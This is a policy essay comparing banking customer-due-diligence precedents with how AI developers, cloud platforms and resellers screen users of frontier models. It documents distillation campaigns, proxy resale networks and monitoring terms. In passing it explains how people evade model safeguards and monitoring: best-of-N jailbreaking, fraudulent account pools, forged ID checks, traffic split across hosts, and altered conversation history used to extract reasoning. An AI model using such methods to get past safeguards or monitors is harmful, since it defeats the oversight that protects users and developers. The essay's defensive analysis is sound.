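# Who should screen the customers of AI resellers? Precedents from correspondent banking and third-party due diligence

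## Customer checks, intermediaries and the AI distribution chain

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, reach many users through firms that did not build them. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models directly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also serve such models from their own data centres, smaller services resell access to many developers' models under one bill, and many applications pass their users' requests to a model that someone else runs. The developers prohibit certain users and uses. Enforcing these prohibitions requires knowing who the user is, and the firm that knows this is often not the one that runs the model.

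Banks have faced the same problem for decades. They move money for another bank's customers, pay out cash through shops they do not own, and hold deposits for people who have only dealt with an app. Legislators, regulators and courts have had to decide which firm must check the customer, how far one firm may rely on another's checks, and who pays when the checks fail. Their decisions are the closest precedents for dividing screening duties between an AI company and its resellers.

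### What a bank does when it checks a customer

Bankers call these checks customer due diligence, or CDD. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendation 10 (FATF, 2012) divides CDD into four measures. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity from reliable, independent sources. It finds the beneficial owner, the living person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. It learns what the relationship is for. Finally, it monitors the account for as long as the relationship lasts.

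Suppose Marta Reis asks a bank to open an account for a small company that imports floor tiles. The bank checks the company's name and number against the public register, looks at Marta's passport, and confirms that she may act for the company. It asks who owns the company and learns that she holds 30 per cent of the shares and her uncle the rest, so it has to identify him too. Marta can sign a declaration about him, but the bank should not rely on that alone under *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors. The bank also records Marta's explanation that the company will pay two Portuguese factories about €20,000 a month.

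Fourteen months later, €300,000 arrives from a company nobody has mentioned and leaves the same afternoon for a third country. The bank notices because it knows what ordinary business looks like for Marta's company, and it asks for an explanation. If it still suspects a crime, it must report to its national financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports, and must not tell Marta. If Marta had refused at the outset to say who owned the company, the bank would have had to turn her away and consider filing a report then.

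The fourth measure depends on the other three. A bank that never learned what the tile company does would have little reason to question a large transfer, because large transfers are common.

### How the standard becomes law, and what "risk-based" means

Ministers of its member countries set up FATF in 1989, and it issued its first Recommendations in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money. The current text dates from 2012, and FATF has amended it repeatedly, most recently in June 2026. The Recommendations do not bind banks directly. Each country writes them into its own law and may adapt them to its legal and financial system, and banks must follow that law. The United States, for example, does this mainly through the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations.

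FATF's leverage over governments comes from inspection and publicity. FATF and nine regional bodies modelled on it evaluate each country's rules and how well they work in practice. More than 200 jurisdictions take part, according to FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025). In the current round of evaluations, each country gets a list of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026). Countries with serious gaps can be put on one of two public lists. According to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025), FATF's 40 members decide by consensus whether to put a country on the "grey list", which brings closer supervision. The "black list" has harsher consequences. In October 2026, according to *International cooperation* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, the black list still held North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and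 FATF repeated its call for all countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks.

The duties also reach beyond banks. Under Recommendation 22, casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers and accountants must carry out CDD for certain kinds of business, and FATF brought virtual-asset firms under its standards in 2018 and 2019. Governments have therefore extended customer checks to new industries several times, though always to keep criminal money out of circulation. Customers of AI companies, however, can misuse the service without any suspicious money changing hands.

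Under a risk-based approach, all four measures normally apply to every customer, but their depth varies with the risk the customer presents. The Basel Committee contrasts a person who wants a small account for everyday banking, for whom basic opening procedures may be enough, with one who plans to keep a large balance and regularly wire money abroad, for whom enhanced checks may be essential. Enhanced checks can include approval by senior management. The approach also protects customers from excessive checks. FATF (2025) changed Recommendation 1 in February 2025 to support financial inclusion, at a time when about 1.4 billion people had no bank account. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.

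### How an intermediary separates knowledge from control

CDD is simplest when the firm that knows the customer also provides the service, but international payments usually involve two or more banks. For example, a furniture maker in Accra might owe $40,000 to a machinery seller in Ohio. Her bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it keeps a dollar account with a bank in New York.

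1. The furniture maker instructs her bank in Accra to pay the seller.
2. The Accra bank debits her account and sends a payment message to the New York bank.
3. The New York bank debits the Accra bank's dollar account and sends the money to the seller's bank in Ohio.
4. The Ohio bank credits the seller.

In the terms of FATF's *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016), the New York bank is the correspondent and the Accra bank is the respondent. The respondent has the furniture maker's identity documents, the names of her business's owners and a record of years of transactions. The correspondent has a message with the names, the account details and the sum, and generally has no relationship with her. But it can refuse the payment, and it can close the dollar account on which every customer of the Accra bank depends. A large international bank may be the correspondent for thousands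 of other banks.

Two FATF rules narrow the gap. Recommendation 16 requires banks to keep information about the payer and the payee attached to the payment message throughout the payment chain. FATF revised it in June 2025 to make each firm's role in the chain clearer, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) reports that countries should be ready by the end of 2030. Recommendation 13 requires the correspondent bank to examine the respondent bank's business, reputation and controls before it opens the account.

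The correspondent does not have to repeat the checks on the furniture maker. FATF stresses this because the phrase "know your customer's customer" had led many banks to believe they had to. The correspondent carries out CDD on the respondent and monitors the payments that come through. If a transaction looks odd, it asks the respondent for information about it, which can lead to questions about a particular customer.

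FATF had a practical reason to draw the line there. Banks had been dropping whole countries and classes of customer to avoid risk altogether, a practice known as de-risking, and the payments then tended to move into less regulated channels. Confusion about the duty was only one cause. FATF also lists low profits, the size of recent fines and the complexity of sanctions rules, and cites a survey in which some banks withdrew purely for financial reasons. Still, a duty to investigate every customer of thousands of foreign banks would have given correspondents one more reason to withdraw.

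### The same chain for a model request

A request to an AI model can pass through a similar series of firms. For example, a student might ask a study app about drug interactions. The app is a wrapper, a product that passes its users' requests to someone else's model. It adds its own instructions and sends the question to an aggregator, a service such as OpenRouter that offers models from many developers through a single API (the interface through which one program calls another). The aggregator chooses where to send the request, in this case a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which runs the model on its own machines. The model provider, such as Anthropic, trained the model and licensed it to the platform. The answer returns by the same route.

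Few requests pass through all of these firms. Many users deal with the provider directly, large companies often buy from a cloud platform, and an aggregator may send a request straight to the provider's API. The host, meaning the firm that runs the model, can therefore be either the cloud platform or the provider.

The host resembles the New York bank because it performs the service, can refuse a request, and can cancel the account of an intermediary on which thousands of other people depend. The wrapper and the aggregator resemble the bank in Accra because they signed the user up. But the comparison fails in three ways. A host can read the request itself, whereas a correspondent bank must guess a payment's purpose from the amount and some names. The student's name normally doesn't reach the host, because AI distribution has no counterpart to Recommendation 16. And when a cloud platform runs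 the model, the model's developer may have no part in the transaction.

### Who can observe what

The most careful public account of visibility along this chain is CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Their subject is the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities by foreign developers, who collect its answers in bulk and train their own models on them. They sort the evidence of such a campaign into four types of signal:

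- Prompt signals show what the requester wants and what the model returns.
- Identity signals show who is asking: the API key, email address, payment card, billing address and age of the account.
- Network signals show where the request comes from, such as the internet address, whether it belongs to a company or a home, and whether it matches the country on the account.
- Behavioural signals show conduct over time, such as the volume of requests, the same template across many accounts, or a sudden move to a newly released model.

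The table applies these types to each firm in the chain. CNAS has no entry for wrappers, so that row is inferred from how such products work. The entry for what an aggregator can see of prompts is inferred in the same way.

| Firm | Prompt | Identity | Network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | What its users type | Whatever it collects at sign-up | Its users' addresses | Its own users only |
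| Aggregator | Requests pass through its systems | Its own account holders, perhaps a wrapper and not the end user | Its customers' addresses, which it can replace with its own | Its customers' use across several hosts |
| Cloud platform, as host | Yes, though privacy terms may limit use | Its direct customer | Its direct customer's address | Activity on its own platform |
| Model provider, as host | Yes | Its direct customer | Its direct customer's address | Activity on its own API |
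| Model provider, when a cloud platform is host | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Unauthorised reseller | Often, if it forwards the requests itself | Its buyers, whom it hides from the host | Its buyers' addresses, which it hides from the host | Its buyers' use, which it mixes together |

CNAS credits developers and cloud platforms with "near-total visibility" into all four types on their own infrastructure, which holds when users connect directly. When users go through an aggregator, the host sees the aggregator's credentials and network address, so a prohibited company's traffic looks like any other traffic from that source. The aggregator has the records that link requests to accounts, but CNAS finds that aggregators have no obligation to share them. A correspondent bank can close the account of a respondent that does not answer a request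 for information. A host could make the same threat to an aggregator, but it would first have to identify which requests to ask about.

Splitting traffic across hosts also defeats detection. If a customer spreads its requests over OpenAI's API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each host sees only a fragment, and an aggregator can do the spreading automatically. Some users run aggregator software such as LiteLLM on their own machines, so the user is also the intermediary and no independent firm has the aggregator's records to hand over.

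Full visibility in the identity column still falls well short of CDD. The account holder supplies the email address and payment card, and CNAS describes a trade in false credentials. Marta's bank checked her company against a public register, found its owner and asked what the account was for. An AI firm that has done none of this can still monitor an account, but it has less to compare the activity with.

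The CNAS scheme also suits model copying better than some other kinds of misuse. Copying a model takes a very large number of requests, and their volume and repetition make the copier detectable. Somebody who wants help with a single dangerous laboratory step may need only a few questions, which leave almost no behavioural trace. The host then has to judge by the prompt, and a malicious user's prompt can be identical to a legitimate researcher's. Telling the two apart requires knowing who they are and what they are working on, and a wrapper or the researcher's own employer is much better placed than the host to know this.

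### What reasonable care has to do with banking rules

If a check fails and someone is harmed, the injured person may sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have taken in its position, and that this failure caused the harm. To decide what care was reasonable, a court weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Another industry's rules and customs can be evidence on both points: if banks have long had to vet the intermediaries that bring them customers, then the danger was foreseeable and a workable precaution existed. Custom in the defendant's own industry does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable for not equipping the tugs with working radios,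 which would have received weather warnings, although tug owners had no general custom of carrying them. A banking rule does not bind an AI company, which can argue that its business differs from banking in ways that would make the precaution useless or ruinously expensive. It can also argue that it owed the victim no duty, because courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate wrongdoing.

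## Unauthorised resale of Claude and ChatGPT through proxy accounts

The care a court expects of an AI company depends partly on what the company could have known about its users. Unauthorised resellers, who sell access to a model without its developer's agreement, try to limit what the developer can know. They open accounts in countries where Anthropic and OpenAI do business and forward requests from customers elsewhere, mainly in China, where neither company offers its models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes Anthropic's rules as the strictest. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any firm majority-owned by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, wherever the firm operates.

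### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic said these competitors had distilled Claude in violation of its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

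| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, tame versions of politically sensitive questions | Metadata (the technical details sent with each request) that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
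| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product roadmap |

Together the three had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using evidence that included IP addresses and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

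According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access and spread the traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

### What 670 exchanges per account shows

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, but Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so the daily rate can't be calculated. A later accusation did include dates. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account in 45 days, or 26 a day. An office worker who uses a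 chatbot all day could send as many, and a programmer with a coding agent could send far more, because the agent may send a new request after every step it takes.

A limit on each account's volume would therefore have to be very low to catch the average account, and it would stop many honest customers too. But some accounts may have been much busier than average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and a volume check might have flagged some of them. The overall average may also understate how busy the accounts were, because the network of 20,000 accounts carried other customers' requests as well.

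Request volume becomes informative once somebody has linked the accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The difficult part is working out which accounts belong together, which requires payment, identity and network records that several different firms may hold.

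### Sellers, prices and customers

Copying is only part of the resale trade. Chinese developers call these proxy services transfer stations, and Qian describes customers who include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. A developer in Shanghai points her coding software at the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server forwards her request to Anthropic through one of the reseller's own accounts, so that it appears to come from that account, and sends back the answer.

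The reseller relies on suppliers of accounts, phone numbers and foreign payment methods. Some of its customers are businesses that build the access into their own products, or smaller resellers that repackage it for individuals. CNAS divides the trade into three technical layers. Two open-source programs, One-API and New-API, manage the pool of accounts and the billing. Rented servers, concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, carry the traffic. Storefronts on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu sell the access, and the top seller of Claude there had recorded over 50,000 transactions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls One-API and New-API legitimate products for distributing requests across several accounts.

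*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers of American models who advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, including about six tenants of one office building in Beijing's Haidian district who spend their days selling access. The account of the building comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which got the figure, six of roughly 30 tenants, from one occupant. The evidence for nationwide estimates is much weaker. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the number of resellers in the tens of thousands, citing a South Korean newspaper.

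Unauthorised resellers charge less than the AI companies, which bill by the token, a small piece of text. Qian found resellers typically charging one yuan, about 14 cents, for tokens with an official price of one dollar, and she puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 per cent. The pattern is similar outside China. In August 2026 The Hacker News reported that two researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, had studied advertisements on cybercrime forums and messaging platforms. One service charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price for Claude and took payment in cryptocurrency.

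Resellers can undercut the official price because somebody else pays the difference. The service that Okta studied collected free introductory credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new accounts on Bedrock, so Amazon bore part of the cost. Other resellers divide one flat-rate subscription among many users, and some use stolen payment cards. Buyers may also receive a cheaper model than the one advertised. Resellers may also sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that systematic harvesting and sale of these records remain unconfirmed, though Okta points out that a proxy operator can see every prompt.

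### Which claims have independent support

The case against the three developers relies on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic published totals and methods but not the underlying records, did not name the partners who corroborated some findings, and used the disclosure to argue for export controls it already favoured. The accusation against Alibaba also comes from Anthropic. CNAS treats the attributions as sound, and adds that OpenAI has also named Chinese entities and that Google has described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without saying who ran it. These other company accounts make it more likely that such campaigns happen, but they do not confirm that MiniMax sent 13 million requests.

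Independent evidence for the resale market is much stronger. Qian drew on public discussions and listings, and the reporters at The Information relied on people in the trade. CNAS scanned the internet for servers running One-API and New-API and found a larger share of them in Hong Kong and Singapore than for similar open-source tools. The Okta researchers found a configuration error that exposed one service's own count of 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service had an estimated 970. Both are small compared with a network of 20,000 accounts, which suggests that the trade includes many small sellers as well as a few wholesalers.

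The least certain point is how the grey market relates to the labs' copying. Qian argues that Anthropic, and the White House in its April memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, mistook a general grey market for something that a few Chinese labs had designed. If resellers do sell their records, a lab could train on Claude's answers without sending any requests itself, so stopping the labs' own requests might not stop the copying. Such sales would not explain away Anthropic's evidence, which includes metadata that it traced to particular researchers.

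### Why suspending accounts did not end the trade

Anthropic closes the accounts it detects, but says that a new one replaces each. Resellers can absorb these bans because an account opened to collect free credits costs little to lose. CNAS found that CloseAI, a reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among its clients, lists a "ban cost" next to its ordinary expenses, so a single ban is unlikely to put it out of business.

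The trade is also modular. Qian observes that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one reseller, a replacement can quickly reconnect the remaining account suppliers and customers. In February Anthropic said that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and was larger than the earlier three combined. The new checks therefore didn't stop large campaigns, but the comparison doesn't prove that they were ineffective, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting such traffic.

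A respondent bank sometimes lets other institutions use its correspondent account, a practice called nesting. If it doesn't disclose this, the correspondent moves money for firms it has never examined. An AI host serving a reseller's account has a similar problem, but a correspondent at least knows that its customer is a bank with customers of its own, so it can ask who is behind an odd payment. The reseller's account looks like that of a student or a small software firm, so the host has no particular reason to ask about other users. If asked, an account holder with something to hide would lie or disappear.

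Stricter identity checks solve only part of this problem. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Suppliers responded by forging documents and recruiting real people to pass the check. A recruit's face matches the passport, but the check does not reveal who really controls the account or what it is for, which Marta's bank also asked about her tile company. Business accounts raise the same problem. DT Next reports that some resellers register shell companies outside China, even in the United States, and buy access through a corporate contract with Anthropic or Amazon. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership can exclude these companies only if somebody finds their beneficial owners.

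When the account is on a cloud platform, screening falls to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and CNAS doubts that their incentives are as strong as the model developer's. A developer suffers if a competitor copies its model, but a cloud platform can sell whichever model leads, and all three already offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot.

### Sanctions, export controls and H.R. 8283

Most proposed remedies target the foreign reseller or developer. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to add foreign resellers to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods. The additions would include foreign aggregators that lack adequate customer checks and have served as conduits. Because resellers reappear under new names, CNAS also calls for guidance advising American hosts to look harder at any new intermediary that shares staff, servers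 or payment channels with a listed one.

The Entity List has a serious gap because the Commerce Department does not currently count answering an API request as supplying a controlled item. A host might therefore lawfully go on serving a listed reseller, though the listing would still create screening obligations and damage the reseller's reputation. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department power over remote access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported in November that the House had passed the bill, which still needs Senate approval.

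Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act could close the gap without new legislation from Congress, because the president can forbid Americans to serve named foreigners. CNAS proposes first freezing the intermediaries' assets and barring American firms from serving the Chinese developers, then freezing the developers' assets only if the copying continues. Just Security has published a similar phased proposal. CNAS also wants the Treasury to warn banks that reseller networks are a financial crime risk. Resellers need cards and bank accounts to pay for subscriptions, so the warning would lead banks to apply their own customer checks to these networks.

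The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would write part of this into law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities of concern are extracting the capabilities of closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Those named could be added to the Entity List and face blocking sanctions. The first names could be public within 210 days of enactment, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* (2026). As described, the bill targets copying, so a reseller whose customers only use the models to write code would probably fall outside it. Neither FDD Action nor CNAS mentions any new duty for the American firms that open the accounts.

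The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, but the bill then stalled. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) showed no floor action by June, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. In early December Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, named three China measures that leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, all about chips. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it lapses and a member must reintroduce it.

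The executive branch has been cautious too. Uren writes that in June it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In July the Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft and possible sanctions (Atlantic Council, 2026). By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese model developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

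### Whether blocking access only feeds the evasion trade

Qian doubts that blocking works at all. Each control, from location blocks to biometric checks, has led to businesses that sell a way around it. Some of these businesses also cause harm by recruiting people in poor countries to lend their identities and by supplying a market in biometric data. Uren expects government disruption to have a limited effect because the trade is too lucrative.

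Resellers' customers pay a fraction of the official rate, which is evidence against the common criticism that access blocks mainly raise the price. The blocks do raise resellers' costs, but free credits, shared subscriptions and fraud more than make up for it. If Anthropic opened to China, some customers would leave for the official service, but others would stay for the discount, and the services that Okta found also attract people who want anonymity. Cutting free credits and subscription sharing might therefore hurt resellers more than another identity check, though honest newcomers would lose their free trial.

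The United States briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and lifted them by the end of June 2026. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models. Banks that drop whole countries to avoid risk similarly shut out legitimate customers along with risky ones.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot call it an attack when Chinese developers train on American models' answers, since American developers call it fair use when they train on the world's writing. This weakens the moral case for punishing the Chinese developers, but it has little bearing on resellers who use stolen cards and false identities. CNAS considers those practices likely crimes under existing American law.

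Anthropic has also tried to make Claude's answers less useful to people who copy the model, which doesn't require knowing who they are. In October 2026, Zhou reports, it stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. This can help against distillation but does little against other misuse. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that had resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Making answers less useful for copying would not stop such customers, because they want individual images rather than training data.

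## How cloud platforms and aggregators screen users of frontier models today

Unauthorised resellers need accounts on the authorised channels, so their trade depends on what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the aggregators check. Most of these checks come from contracts rather than statutes. The contracts require little information about who a customer is, but for the strongest models they now let a host store and inspect everything the customer sends.

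### Opening an account

Amazon Bedrock offers models from many developers, and any Amazon Web Services (AWS) account with a valid payment method and the right permissions can use most of them. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, Anthropic also requires first-time Claude customers to submit a form with their company's name, website and industry, the intended use, and whether the users will be internal, external or both. Students can give a GitHub profile instead of a company website. Customers get access as soon as they submit the form.

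The form covers one of the four CDD measures, the purpose of the relationship. It has no field for the company's owners, although Anthropic refuses firms majority-owned by Chinese companies. AWS or Anthropic could look up the applicant's name and website later, but by then the applicant already has access to the model. One form also covers every account in an organisation, and customers who connect through a Bedrock endpoint called bedrock-mantle don't have to fill it in. Customers who answer that outsiders will use the model have disclosed that they are intermediaries, but the form has no questions about who the outsiders are or how the customers screen them.

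Google's Vertex AI is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). To enable Claude Fable 5 there, customers on Google Cloud's standard terms answer questions about their company and use case, accept Anthropic's terms and consent to a safety addendum. The employee who consents needs an administrative permission and must confirm that they can bind the organisation. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, a service on Azure, and lets customers sign in with Entra ID, its system for staff accounts. This helps a company control which employees use the model, but a shell company could use it too.

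Anthropic is much more selective with its Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

### What the host reads and keeps

Once an account is open, the firm that runs the model usually does the monitoring. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026. The 30-day period for OpenAI's models on Azure comes from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), an answer by a Microsoft employee. Microsoft's current documentation gives no period.

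| Service and model | Who looks for abuse | What the host keeps | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | AWS's automated tools | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| Bedrock, older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 | AWS's automated tools | No prompts or answers | No prompts or answers |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | AWS's automated tools and staff | All traffic, up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
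| Azure, OpenAI's models | Microsoft's automated tools and staff | Samples of suspicious use, up to 30 days | No prompts or answers |
| Azure, Claude | Anthropic | For Fable, all traffic for at least 30 days | Anthropic runs the model and processes the traffic |
| Google Cloud, Google's ordinary models | Google's automated tools and staff | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google is the developer |
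| Google Cloud, other developers' strongest models | Google and the developer | All traffic, up to 30 days | Varies by model |

A customer who uses OpenAI's models and Claude through one Azure account could be monitored by a different company for each, because monitoring depends on who runs the model. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. Anthropic operates Claude on Azure, and InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content out of Azure to Anthropic's reviewers.

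When a host finds something suspicious, it usually asks the customer about it, much as a correspondent bank asks a respondent about an odd payment. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS emails the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't answer. Microsoft normally gives customers a chance to explain or remedy the abuse and to prevent a recurrence, unless the abuse is severe or repeated. A wrapper with one abusive user could satisfy such a request by removing that user, in which case Amazon and Microsoft would be relying on the wrapper to find the right person.

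Some customers are exempt from part of the monitoring. By default, Google Cloud does not log prompts to its ordinary models for abuse monitoring if the customer has a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a negotiated contract that large organisations tend to have. A large aggregator might have one too, and the exemption does not exclude customers who resell. Microsoft lets some managed customers apply to switch off storage and human review, but it can still run automated checks on their traffic and limit their access if it detects severe or recurring abuse.

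### Stricter terms for the strongest models

Anthropic calls its most capable models Covered Models and attaches extra conditions to them on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in November 2026, three versions of Fable and three of Mythos. With these models, prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default, even for customers who otherwise have an agreement that nothing will be stored.

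According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Each attempt may look like an ordinary refused request, and a host that deletes every request immediately can't see the series.

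When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). With every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed with AWS. By November Amazon had replaced the arrangement. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the traffic, its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic receives none of the content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still allow more sharing than this, because customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review data from Covered Models, including data that passes through a cloud platform.

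Keeping the logs at AWS protects customers' confidentiality but makes it harder to trace a campaign that a proxy network has split across hosts. Anthropic can connect suspicious requests on its own API and on Azure, and AWS can connect those on Bedrock, but they would have to compare findings to join the two sets. They could do this without exchanging prompts. In June 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share with developers metrics from the automated classifiers that sort requests by type of harm. A developer might learn from these metrics that abuse of its model was rising, but not necessarily which customer was responsible.

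Google has a separate contract for what it calls Advanced AI. The category includes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, and newer Claude Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the customer authorises Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's own account for up to 30 days, and to review them by machine or, where necessary, by hand. An earlier version, from May 2026, allowed 60 days.

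Google and Anthropic give different accounts of what happens to Fable 5 data. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic says in its guidance that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Google's systems, but neither company explains it that way. Google's terms for the cyber-permissive version of its own Gemini 4 Argon are less strict on data handling, since the logs stay in the customer's environment and customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

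Some customers have resisted the stricter terms. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the 30-day rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Anthropic has since offered some organisations a temporary exemption from storage and is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time filters still apply to exempt customers. But a request that looks harmless by itself would pass those filters, and there would be no log to search later for a harmful pattern across requests.

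### What a reseller has to pass on

Google's addendum contains the clearest duty for authorised resellers. A partner that resells Advanced AI to customers who haven't accepted Google's terms must put equivalent obligations in its contract with them. The contract must also let Google enforce those obligations directly against the customer. Without that right, a customer could refuse to let Google review its prompts because it had dealt only with the reseller.

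The obligations that pass down concern data storage and review. The addendum doesn't require the partner to verify its customers' identities, find out who owns them or report suspicious ones. It applies to partners that Google has appointed to resell or supply its cloud products, so it may not cover a wrapper or aggregator with an ordinary Google Cloud account, even though that business passes the model on to other people. AWS takes a simpler approach and holds customers responsible for what their end users put into Bedrock and for what comes out.

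Customers of OpenRouter, the aggregator in the earlier example, normally reach a host through OpenRouter's account. They can instead connect their own key from a cloud platform or developer, which gives the host a direct relationship with them. In 2025 OpenRouter told users that it stored prompts and answers only if they opted in to logging. It kept technical records, such as token counts, for everyone. If a host asked about a suspicious request from several weeks earlier, OpenRouter might therefore be able to identify the account that sent it but have no copy of its content.

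OpenRouter's API, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, has an optional field in which an app can pass a code identifying each of its users. A host that received these codes could block one user without cutting off everyone else on the account. The code needn't reveal a name, because the app can keep the list that links codes to people. But the app chooses the codes, and a dishonest app could send a new code with every request.

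### The proposed duty to identify cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that the US government should extend the banks' approach to firms that rent out computing power. These firms would have to identify customers who buy enough of it to develop advanced AI, and report the risky ones. Egan and Heim were concerned that a foreign developer barred from buying advanced chips could rent them through a cloud platform instead.

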